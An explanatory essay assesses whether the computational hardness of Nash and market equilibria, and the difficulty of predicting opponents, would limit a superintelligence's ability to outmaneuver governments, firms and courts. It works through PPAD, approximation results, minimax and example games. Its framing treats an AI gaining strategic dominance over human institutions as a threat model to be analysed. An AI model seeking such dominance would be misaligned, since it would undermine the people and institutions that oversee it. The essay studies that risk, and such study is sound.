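# Hard-to-compute equilibria and hard-to-predict opponents as limits on a superintelligence's strategic advantage

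## The argument and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. Computational complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires, whatever method is used to solve it. Researchers combining the two fields have found strong reasons to think that some strategic problems cannot be solved efficiently by any method. Some critics of the more alarming forecasts about artificial intelligence draw on results of this kind. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more able than people at nearly every intellectual task, would still have to compute its plans, and the same mathematical limits would apply to it. Could such a system fail to outmaneuver governments, firms and courts because good strategy is too hard to compute?

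Strategic dominance here means doing reliably better than every opponent or coalition in the contests that decide who controls outcomes. Being able to beat each rival individually is not enough, because rivals who would lose alone can pool their votes, money or armies. A system that beat every trading firm at trading would still lack strategic dominance if a legislature could close the market.

The phrase resembles the textbook term "dominant strategy" but means something different. A dominant strategy gives its player at least as good an outcome as any alternative, whatever the other players do. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, yet someone who read opponents' habits well could win at it year after year.

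Strategic dominance also differs from winning through greater resources or better technology. An army with ten times the tanks can win under mediocre generals, and a firm with a patent on a better battery can take a market without outthinking its competitors. The objection examined here concerns only the advantage that comes from making better choices with the resources and technology one already has. Even if it succeeds completely, a superintelligence could still win by acquiring more resources or inventing better technology.

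### The objection

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the objection runs:

1. To outmaneuver opponents reliably, a player needs either optimal play or accurate prediction of what the opponents will do.
2. Optimal play is intractable for any reasoner.
3. Predicting strategic opponents, people and institutions is intractable or impossible.
4. So superior intelligence gives only a small strategic advantage.

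Different writers supply different parts of this argument. The general idea behind premise 2, that computational hardness limits what intelligence can do, is at least a decade old. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives it as one reason to doubt runaway machine intelligence, since even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster still, and no amount of power makes an undecidable problem (one that no algorithm can settle in every case) decidable.

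Keith Adams, managing partner and co-founder of the venture firm Pebblebed, has recently put the argument more bluntly. Pebblebed's profile of him, *Keith Adams*, also credits him with founding Facebook's AI research laboratory. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" because the word has no technical definition, whereas hardness has one and applies to every possible program. He concludes that people who want barriers around AI should build them out of hard problems, as cryptographers do. Even without such barriers, he argues, hard problems turn up often enough in ordinary settings that they would probably constrain a superintelligence much as they constrain people. He is arguing against the case for drastic measures such as halting AI research, and he admits that he has no exact translation of cryptography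 into AI safety.

Adams's essay contains no games and no opponents. His examples of hard problems are planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities, finding values that make a logical formula true, and packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. To apply his argument to strategic dominance, one also has to assume that contests for power consist largely of problems like these, and that a contestant who cannot solve them exactly gains little from finding better approximate solutions than everyone else.

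The argument depends most on the second addition, and the four-line version leaves it unstated. If premises 1 to 3 are all true, no player can reliably outmaneuver others. It is a further claim that the remaining advantage is *small*, and this depends on how much better one imperfect player can be than another. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, a reply to the general complexity argument, writes this step out as separate premises before attacking them. Premise 1 is also open to doubt, since a player only has to be better than an opponent to beat them, and that may fall far short of optimal play.

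Others have also defended premise 3. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman base a similar conclusion on the unpredictability of large societies over long horizons. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) instead offers a theorem against the possibility of an AI that outperforms humans in every game. The theorem needs three assumptions: the human is rational, has access to the AI's strategy, and has a mind that the AI can neither program nor predict. The paper also considers what happens when each assumption fails, and in every case the AI may come out ahead. Without access, for instance, the human must guess the AI's strategy and may guess wrong. Access is a strong assumption, since few governments can read a rival's plans. The theorem also gives premise 3 little independent support, because it assumes rather than shows that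 the human is unpredictable.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

To test the premises one needs to know what "optimal play" could mean when the best choice depends on somebody else's. Matching pennies is about the smallest game that brings out the difficulty. Two players each place a penny on the table, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's coin. If the coins match, the first player (the matcher) wins the other's penny. If they differ, the second player (the mismatcher) wins. A *payoff matrix* lists what each player gets for every combination of actions, here with the matcher's payoff first:

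| | Mismatcher shows heads | Mismatcher shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum* game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In a *general-sum* game, the numbers can add up to anything. For example, a strike can hurt both the company and the workers, and a settlement can leave both better off. Most dealings between institutions are general-sum. Whether a game is zero-sum greatly affects how hard it is to solve.

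A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against the other players' given strategies. If the mismatcher always shows heads, the matcher's best response is heads. But then the mismatcher does better by switching to tails, after which the matcher does better by switching to tails too. The cycle never ends, so no pair of fixed actions is stable.

The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a choice of action by fixed probabilities. Let the matcher show heads with probability *p* and the mismatcher with probability *q*. Against that *q*, showing heads earns the matcher +1 with probability *q* and −1 with probability 1 − *q*, which averages 2*q* − 1. Showing tails averages 1 − 2*q*. Weighting the two by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the matcher's average payoff:

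*p*(2*q* − 1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*q*) = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

The mismatcher's average payoff is the negative of the matcher's. Suppose both probabilities are one half. With *q* = ½ the second bracket is zero, so the matcher averages zero whatever *p* is. With *p* = ½ the first bracket is zero, so the mismatcher also averages zero whatever *q* is. Neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and a set of strategies with that property, one per player, is a *Nash equilibrium*.

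This is the only equilibrium in the game. If *q* were above one half, the matcher's best response would be to show heads every time. The mismatcher would then do best by showing tails every time, which would make *q* zero and contradict the assumption. The same reasoning rules out *q* below one half. If *q* is exactly one half but *p* is not, the mismatcher can gain by changing *q*.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium of this kind if players can randomize over their actions. His proof shows that an equilibrium exists but gives no quick way to find one.

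Players might settle for an approximate equilibrium. In an *ε-approximate equilibrium*, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. In matching pennies, a win is then worth 1 and a loss 0, and each player averages 0.5 at the equilibrium. Suppose the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time while the mismatcher shows heads and tails equally often. Both still average 0.5, but the mismatcher could win 60 percent of rounds by always showing tails, a gain of 0.1. The matcher can't gain by changing strategy, because the mismatcher still shows each side half the time. The pair of strategies is therefore a 0.1-approximate equilibrium.

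Matching pennies took one line of algebra to solve because each player has only two actions. In a larger game, an equilibrium may use some actions and leave others out. A player with 50 actions has about a quadrillion (10^15) possible sets of actions to mix over, which is too many to try one by one. Complexity theory addresses whether there is a faster method.

### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists measure a method by how its running time grows with the size of the input. A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, with an input of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps finishes in a thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years. If the machine were a thousand times faster, the second method could handle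 an input of size only 110 in the same time. This arithmetic is the most persuasive support for the objection, because it shows that a vast advantage in computing power can make almost no difference on some problems.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method can decide in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that anyone can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it has been open for 55 years.

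Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the gap between checking an answer and finding one with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route 855,597 units long. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length by adding up the legs. By June researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a difference of under a hundredth of one percent. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer. A delivery company would have lost nothing by using Helsgaun's route before the proof was finished, because it was already the shortest.

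Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction is a fast procedure for turning any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that the answer to the second gives the answer to the first. Suppose direct roads join some pairs of *n* towns, and we want to know whether a round trip can visit every town once using only those roads. We can turn this into a question about distances by setting the distance between two towns to 1 if a road joins them and 2 if none does, then asking whether a round trip that visits every town once can have total length *n*. The trip has *n* legs, each at least 1 long, so its length is *n* only if every leg is a road. A fast method for the distance problem would therefore also give a fast method for the road problem, so the distance problem is at least as hard.

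A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The general form of the Swedish problem, which asks whether there is a round trip within a given budget, is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. NP-completeness applies to yes-or-no questions, and asking whether a Nash equilibrium exists is trivial because one always does. Theorists therefore place the problem of finding an equilibrium in a separate class, PPAD.

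### Conjectures and worst cases

Nearly all the hardness results that bear on strategy are conditional. They show that no polynomial-time method exists if P ≠ NP, or if some similar conjecture is true. Adams concedes that P ≠ NP is unproven but says that all serious people who study the question believe it.

Results announced since his essay have tested that kind of confidence. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. The algorithms would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the hardest cases of 3-SAT need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Eurasia Review reports the refutation as a claim, while the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson treats it as established. *I've been drinking wine in my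 kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which both companies released in November, raised it to 96. Although his confidence in P ≠ NP has barely changed, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a standard assumption, and some lower bounds for approximate equilibria depend on a related hypothesis.

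A proof that P = NP would not necessarily provide a usable method either, because a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to run if its exponent is enormous. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Axios (*AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026) that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

The results also concern worst cases as inputs grow. A problem is hard if no efficient method solves every instance, but many instances may still be easy, and so may any single game of fixed size. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in concluding that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, since banks rely on computational hardness every day. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* is more careful. It acknowledges that much of AI consists of heuristics for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but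 argues that for some classes of problem even finding a good approximation is intractable.

However, cryptography is a poor guide to other settings in this respect. A cipher needs problems that stay hard when instances are drawn at random, which is a stronger requirement than P ≠ NP, and cryptographers choose their problems to meet it. Trade negotiations and lawsuits involve problems that nobody chose for their hardness. Adams's claim that ordinary settings contain enough hard problems to constrain a superintelligence is therefore an empirical one about which instances come up, and he gives no evidence on how often the hard ones do.

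## Why finding a Nash equilibrium is hard

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the difficulty is in finding one. In a two-player game, anyone can quickly check a proposed equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff under it with what that player would get by switching to each available action.

Theorists classify problems that always have a solution by the argument that proves one exists. For Nash equilibria, the argument is that if every node of a finite directed graph has at most one incoming arrow and at most one outgoing arrow, a path that starts at a node with no incoming arrow must end at a node with no outgoing arrow. The class PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed version"), which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, contains the search problems whose solutions exist for this reason.

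### A path through an enormous graph

The standard PPAD problem is End-of-the-Line. Its graph has one node for every string of *n* bits, so 100 bits give about 10^30 nodes. That is far too many to list, so two small circuits describe the arrows between them. For any node, the successor circuit returns a candidate for the next node and the predecessor circuit returns a candidate for the previous one. An arrow runs from *u* to *v* only if the successor of *u* is *v* and the predecessor of *v* is *u*, so no node has more than one arrow in or more than one arrow out. The all-zeros string has an arrow out and none in. The task is to find any other node where a path starts or ends.

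With three bits there are only eight nodes, so the circuits' outputs fit in a table. A circuit returns its own input when there is no arrow to follow.

| Node | Successor | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 111 | 010 |
| 011 | 110 | 101 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 000 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 010 |

The path from 000 runs to 101, then 011, then 110, where it stops, so 110 is a solution. A second path runs from 010 to 111, and both of its ends are also solutions. The nodes 001 and 100 point at each other in a loop, so neither is a solution.

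The walk in this example took three steps. With 100 bits, it could pass through a large share of the 10^30 nodes, which is too many for any computer to visit. A faster method would have to work out where paths end by analysing the circuits, and nobody has found one that works in general.

If P = NP, every PPAD problem is easy, but PPAD problems might be easy even if P ≠ NP, so their hardness is a separate assumption. Some of the evidence for it comes from cryptography. *PPAD is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) shows that a fast method for solving every PPAD problem would break at least one of two assumptions that cryptographers use. The first, for learning with errors (LWE), is that nobody can efficiently recover secret numbers from many linear equations containing small random errors. The second, for iterated squaring, is that there is no shortcut for squaring a number over and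 over modulo a large composite number.

### How paths lead to equilibria

Two older theorems link paths to games. The first, Sperner's lemma, concerns a large triangle cut into many small ones. The large triangle's three corners are coloured red, yellow and blue. Every other corner of a small triangle is also coloured. If it lies on a side of the large triangle, it must take one of the two colours at that side's ends, and if it lies inside, it may take any of the three. The lemma states that some small triangle has corners of all three colours.

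The proof follows a walk through the small triangles, where every small edge with one red and one yellow end counts as a door. A three-coloured triangle has exactly one door, and every other small triangle has either two or none. A walk that enters a triangle through one door can therefore leave through another unless the triangle has all three colours. The walk never returns to a triangle it has visited, because the earlier visit used up both of its doors. Doors to the outside occur only on the red–yellow side, and their number is odd because the colours along that side start at red and finish at yellow. Each walk that enters from outside and comes back out uses two of these outer doors, so at least one walk must stay inside and end in a three-coloured triangle. Finding that triangle by following the walk is an instance of the End-of-the-Line problem, with triangles as nodes.

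Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the second link, states that any continuous map of the triangle into itself leaves some point where it was. To find such a point approximately, colour each point red if the map moves it towards the side opposite the red corner, and use yellow and blue in the same way. If more than one colour fits, pick any of them. The colouring obeys Sperner's rule, so there is a tiny triangle with corners of all three colours. These corners are very close together but move towards three different sides, which is possible under a continuous map only if they hardly move. The same argument works in higher dimensions.

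Nash applied Brouwer's theorem to a map on strategies. For each action *a*, let *g*(*a*) be the amount by which *a* would beat the player's current average payoff, or zero if it would not. The map replaces the probability *x*(*a*) with

(*x*(*a*) + *g*(*a*)) / (1 + the sum of all the player's gains *g*)

and does this for every player at once. In the earlier example of matching pennies, in which the matcher shows heads 60 percent of the time, the mismatcher could gain 0.1 by switching to tails. The map therefore lowers the mismatcher's probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. A point that the map leaves unchanged is a set of strategies from which nobody can gain, which is a Nash equilibrium.

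So anyone who could solve End-of-the-Line quickly could also find equilibria quickly. Papadimitriou proved this in 1994, along with the result that finding Brouwer fixed points in three dimensions is PPAD-complete. Whether finding equilibria was as hard as solving End-of-the-Line remained open for another decade.

### Building games out of paths

In 2005, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that equilibria are hard to find by translating every instance of End-of-the-Line into a game whose equilibria give a solution to that instance. They turned the graph into a continuous map whose fixed points lie only near the ends of paths, wrote the map as a sequence of arithmetic operations, and built small games that carry out the arithmetic.

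A game that copies a number illustrates this. The source plays "up" with probability *x*, and the copier plays "up" with probability *y*. A third player, the judge, names one of the two and earns 1 if that player plays "up". The copier earns 1 for playing "up" when the judge names the source, and for playing "down" when the judge names the copier. In every equilibrium, *y* equals *x*. If *y* were larger, the judge would always name the copier, so the copier would always play "down" and *y* would be 0, which can't be larger than *x*. If *y* were smaller, the judge would always name the source, so the copier would always play "up" and *y* would be 1, which can't be smaller than *x*. Similar games add, subtract and compare numbers, and a network of many such games can compute almost anything.

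Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou then compressed the network into a game with four players. Within months other proofs reduced the number to three, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng reduced it to two, a case many had expected to be easier. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Chen and Deng's later paper with Shang-Hua Teng extends the result to approximate equilibria when ε shrinks like 1 divided by a fixed power of the number of actions. These results cover general-sum games, but a polynomial-time method exists for two-player zero-sum games.

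The two-player proof uses *generalized circuits*, networks of gates whose outputs can feed back into their own inputs and whose values may each contain some error. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, a preprint by Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), shows that finding a consistent set of values is hard even when the arithmetic is imperfect. The problem is PPAD-complete if the permitted error is a constant below 1/6, and solvable in polynomial time if it is 1/6 or more.

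The Lemke–Howson algorithm, published in 1964, finds an equilibrium of a two-player game by starting from an artificial solution and moving along a path of neighbouring candidates. Like the simplex method for linear programming, it often finishes quickly. But Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which every starting choice leads to an exponentially long path. The number of steps grows at least as fast as about 1.43^n, where n is the number of actions. Ignoring constant factors, that is around 10^31 steps for 200 actions. In the simplest of these games, the only equilibrium uses every action, so a method that tried that combination first would find it immediately. Savani and von Stengel therefore extended the construction to games in which trying combinations of actions also takes exponential time on average.

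### Asking for a particular equilibrium

Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard, but theorists don't call it NP-complete, because every game has an equilibrium. Suppose someone found a reduction from logical formulas to games, so that from any equilibrium of the game we could work out either how to satisfy the formula or that nothing satisfies it. The game built from an unsatisfiable formula would still have an equilibrium, and that equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that the formula has no solution. Complexity theorists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no such proof (the conjecture that NP differs from coNP), so they do not expect to find such a reduction.

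The obstacle disappears when one asks for an equilibrium with a property that all of the game's equilibria might lack. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives each player at least a stated payoff, or whether it has more than one equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm later obtained many such results from a single construction. It turns a Boolean formula into a game that always has a poor fallback equilibrium and has better ones only if some assignment of values to the variables makes the formula true.

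How hard it is to find an equilibrium with a given property depends on whether a game might have no such equilibrium. An equilibrium is quasi-strict if each player gives some probability to every action that is a best response. Every two-player game has at least one quasi-strict equilibrium, and *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding one is PPAD-complete, which in this classification is no harder than finding any equilibrium at all.

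These results matter because strategists rarely want just any equilibrium. A government negotiating a treaty, for example, wants the equilibrium that is best for itself, and finding that one is NP-hard.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

A player might not care about gains of a hundredth of the range of payoffs. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed that allowing for such small gains makes the problem much easier in theory. Take an exact equilibrium, draw *k* actions at random from each player's mixed strategy, and let each player mix over the drawn actions in proportion to how often they came up. By the law of large numbers, every action earns nearly the same against the sample as against the original strategy. The typical error shrinks like 1/√*k*, and keeping all *n* actions accurate at once costs only a factor of log *n*. Their proof needs

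*k* ≥ 12 ln *n* / ε²

draws, where ln is the natural logarithm. At least one sample of this size therefore forms an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm doesn't need to know the exact equilibrium. It tries every possible sample and checks each pair, which takes about *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε² steps. Theorists call such running times *quasi-polynomial*, because for a fixed ε the exponent grows, but only logarithmically.

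A quasi-polynomial search can still be hopelessly slow. For a million actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 16,600 draws, so each player needs to mix over fewer than 2 percent of the available actions. This greatly reduces the search from roughly 10^301,000 sets of actions per player, but still leaves more than 10^36,000 samples to try. For a thousand actions, the formula gives about 8,300 draws, more than there are actions, so it doesn't reduce the search. The theorem is more useful for showing that near-equilibria can be fairly simple, even if they are hard to find.

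Probably no method is much faster than the sampling algorithm for every ε. In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, Rubinstein (2016) proved that for some constant ε above zero, any method needs about *n* to the power log *n* steps, apart from a small correction in the exponent. This nearly matches the sampling algorithm's running time. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which states that End-of-the-Line takes time exponential in the size of its circuits, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. The proof also doesn't specify the hard ε, which could be so small that no negotiator or trader would notice a gain of that size.

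For two-player games in general, the best approximation guaranteed by a known polynomial-time algorithm was about 0.339 from 2008 until 2023, when it improved to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. For symmetric games, in which both players face the same options and payoffs, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives about 0.293. These guarantees are weak. In matching pennies, a matcher who shows heads 80 percent of the time against a fair mismatcher forms a 0.3-approximate equilibrium, even though this is poor play by the matcher. But the guarantees cover the worst case, and an algorithm may do far better on most games. A polynomial-time algorithm that reaches 0.1 or 0.01 on every two-player game could still exist.

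The outlook is worse with more players, according to an October 2026 preprint. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims quasi-polynomial hardness for every constant ε below 1, provided that the game has enough players. The proof starts from a two-player game that is hard at Rubinstein's small ε and builds a larger game in which each player receives either 0 or 1, and the average payoff stays close to zero whatever the players do. Given any strategies in the larger game, a short calculation looks for an approximate equilibrium of the original. If it fails, every player in the larger game could have earned almost 1 by switching strategies. So if the players could gain even slightly less than that by switching, the calculation finds an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

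The number of players needed to make the problem hard depends on ε. A known polynomial-time algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium with ε = 1 − 1/*k* in any *k*-player game, so at ε = 0.9 a hard game needs at least eleven players. Deng and colleagues prove that some constant number of players is enough for each ε, but do not specify the number. They measure running time against the size of the full payoff table, which has 100 billion cells for eleven players with ten actions each.

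For two players, increasing the required accuracy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01 multiplies the exponent in the sampling algorithm's running time by 100. Earlier lower bounds did not rule out a method whose exponent grew only tenfold. In another preprint, *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, Golowich (2026) argues that the hundredfold growth is essentially unavoidable. His theorem applies when ε shrinks towards zero as the game grows, though more slowly than 1/√*n*.

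Both preprints are weeks or months old and have not been peer reviewed, and AI systems did much of the mathematics. Golowich generated his results with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and describes his role as "cheerleader" and "cleaner". Deng and colleagues used two later OpenAI models to find and simplify their main proof, and say they checked everything themselves.

The results also rest on unproven conjectures. Deng and colleagues assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, as Rubinstein does. Golowich adds the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, roughly that certain PPAD problems stay hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints. OpenAI has released a claimed proof of that conjecture, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos knew of no independent verification as of October.

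### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Deng and colleagues conclude that the faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 do not directly contradict the version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. That version is a separate claim about a different problem, and it already allows savings of the size that the new algorithms achieve. When OpenAI announced its 3-SAT result, Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that the proof-checking program Lean had accepted the proof and that a group including two originators of the original hypothesis would examine it.

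Some other results on equilibria did rely on the original hypothesis. One showed that the hypothesis would be false if a method much faster than the sampling algorithm could find approximate equilibria with nearly the highest possible total payoff. Since the hypothesis has now been refuted anyway, this result no longer counts against such a method. But a polynomial-time method would also solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in time of roughly 2 to the power √*n*, much faster than the new algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, still rules out speed-ups of this kind, and they consider the conjecture plausible.

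The new algorithms also don't help solve any actual problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe contains only roughly 2^266 atoms. The refutation overturned a standard assumption about growth rates without changing what any computer can do. The lower bounds for equilibria are also about growth rates, so they call for the same caution when applied to actual problems.

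### Markets and auctions

Market equilibria can also be hard to compute. In a *Fisher market*, a standard model in economics, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods, and an equilibrium is a set of prices at which demand for every good equals supply. Polynomial-time algorithms can find these prices if each extra unit of a good is worth as much to a buyer as the last. The problem becomes PPAD-complete if the value of extra units falls in steps, as when someone values a first loaf of bread more than a third.

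Clearing the market approximately is also PPAD-complete if supply and demand for every good must match to within any fixed fraction below 1/11, or about 9 percent. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, May 2026, expanding on their 2024 conference paper) proves this. The proof rules out a polynomial-time method assuming only that PPAD ≠ P, so problems with the Exponential Time Hypothesis do not affect it. Later work raised the threshold to 1/9.

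Deligkas and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can clear every market. They write that their result essentially rules out polynomial-time algorithms that can clear a market in practice, which goes further than the proof. Their hard markets encode logic circuits, with a high price standing for 1, a low price for 0, and specially designed buyers acting as logic gates. Nobody has shown that wheat or labour markets contain such structures. The problem also becomes easy if either the number of goods or the number of buyers stays fixed while the other grows. Still, the result applies to a planner of any intelligence, so neither a superintelligence that took over an economy's price-setting nor the traders it replaced would have an efficient general method for finding clearing prices.

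A small change in a market's rules can determine whether its equilibria are hard to compute. Advertisers who bid in many online auctions often scale down their bids by a constant factor so that their budgets last, a practice known as pacing. When winners pay their own bids, the scaling factors have a unique equilibrium that a polynomial-time algorithm can find. When winners pay the second-highest bid, finding any equilibrium, even an approximate one, is PPAD-complete, according to research that *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reviews. An institution's designers can therefore make its equilibria easier or harder to compute, possibly without knowing it.

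### How often are games hard?

Premise 2 of the objection requires that hard games occur in contests for power, which hardness proofs can't establish. Studying random games is one way to look for evidence. Imre Bárány, Santosh Vempala and Adrian Vetta analysed two-player games in which every payoff is an independent random draw. They showed that as the number of actions grows, the probability approaches 1 that such a game has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most two actions. For two players with 50 actions each, there are about 1.5 million ways to choose two actions per player, and a laptop can check them all. The previous section counted about a quadrillion possible sets of actions for just one of those players.

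Payoffs in real contests are related rather than random. A country's gains from one trade policy, for example, depend on the same geography and industries as its gains from another. Randomness might still make equilibria easier to find if small changes to the payoffs turned hard games into easy ones. The simplex method for linear programming takes exponential time on some carefully built inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng showed that adding slight random noise to the inputs makes its expected running time polynomial. If the same held for games, hard cases would almost never occur in practice, because real payoffs aren't that finely tuned.

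Shant Boodaghians, Joshua Brakensiek, Samuel Hopkins and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2020 that finding an equilibrium in some two-player games remains PPAD-hard after noise is added to every payoff, even when the noise is a constant fraction of the payoff range however large the game is. This is compatible with the result on random games because the noise here is added to games that were built to be hard. The theorem is about exact equilibria of the noisy game, and the sampling algorithm can still find approximate ones in quasi-polynomial time.

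Experiments again suggest that equilibria are often easier to find. Ryan Porter, Eugene Nudelman and Yoav Shoham tested a simple method on a large collection of game types from economics and computer science. It tries small sets of actions first, gives priority to sets of equal size for the two players, and discards actions that cannot belong to an equilibrium. It performed well against Lemke–Howson and other established algorithms on many types of game, largely because many of the games had equilibria with only a few actions per player. It took longer on games in which one player's payoffs tended to be high where the other's were low.

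These test games are better evidence about strategic problems in general than markets constructed to encode circuits, but they are biased toward games that people can describe and analyse. Such games probably have simpler equilibria than a dispute among thirty governments, for which nobody has a payoff table to test. The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of premise 2, that no reasoner is likely to have an efficient method for finding exact equilibria in every general-sum game. It is unknown how many of the games that decide who holds power are hard cases.

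## What an equilibrium is worth to a player who wants to win

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy prevents losses but does not necessarily produce wins, and in general-sum games it may not even prevent losses. A player who cannot compute an equilibrium is at a disadvantage only if having one would help them win. Premise 1 of the objection, that reliable outmaneuvering requires either optimal play or accurate prediction, assumes that it would.

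### The value as a ceiling

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the *minimax theorem* for two-player zero-sum games. Suppose each player cautiously chooses a mixed strategy, assuming the opponent will find the most damaging reply. The best average payoff one player can guarantee then equals the lowest average payoff to which the other can hold them. This number is the *value* of the game. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when both players are being cautious in this sense.

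Matching pennies has a value of zero. Suppose the matcher wins three pennies instead of one when both coins show heads. A matcher who shows heads with probability *p* then averages 4*p* − 1 against heads and 1 − 2*p* against tails. The matcher's worst-case average is highest when these are equal, at *p* = 1/3, and the matcher then wins a third of a penny per round on average, whatever the mismatcher does. The mismatcher can hold the matcher to that average by also showing heads with probability 1/3. Even a genius playing as the mismatcher would lose a third of a penny per round, on average, to anyone who knew the right probability and used a die to randomize.

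With more actions, the same calculation becomes a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities and the guaranteed payoff *v*. Each of the opponent's actions adds one inequality, which requires the player's average payoff against that action to be at least *v*. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs have existed since 1979, so the PPAD-hardness of general-sum games does not extend to two-player zero-sum games.

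Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, also has a value of zero. Even a superintelligence can't beat, on average, an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time, because every reply wins, loses and ties equally often. Suppose instead that the opponent throws rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. A player who always throws paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.10 per round. Over a thousand rounds that is about 100 points, and luck typically moves the total by only about 26 either way. A player who mixed equally would average zero against the same opponent.

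The 40/30/30 strategy therefore has an exploitability of 0.10. Always throwing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who noticed could switch to scissors and win every round. Players who depart from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's weakness usually become exploitable themselves.

Premise 1 already fails in this small game. The paper player has not computed an equilibrium and cannot predict any particular throw, but can profit just by knowing that the opponent throws rock more often than scissors. The ceiling applies only if the opponent plays at or near equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone can do that by rolling a die. In a contest too large for the weaker side to compute an equilibrium, that side loses its best defence.

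### Equilibria that protect nobody

Suppose two firms must each choose between two incompatible technical standards, X and Y. They earn nothing unless they choose the same one, and they disagree about which is better.

| | Firm B chooses X | Firm B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A chooses X** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm A chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The players are in equilibrium if both choose X or if both choose Y. But if A aims for the first equilibrium and B for the second, each gets the worst payoff in the table. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

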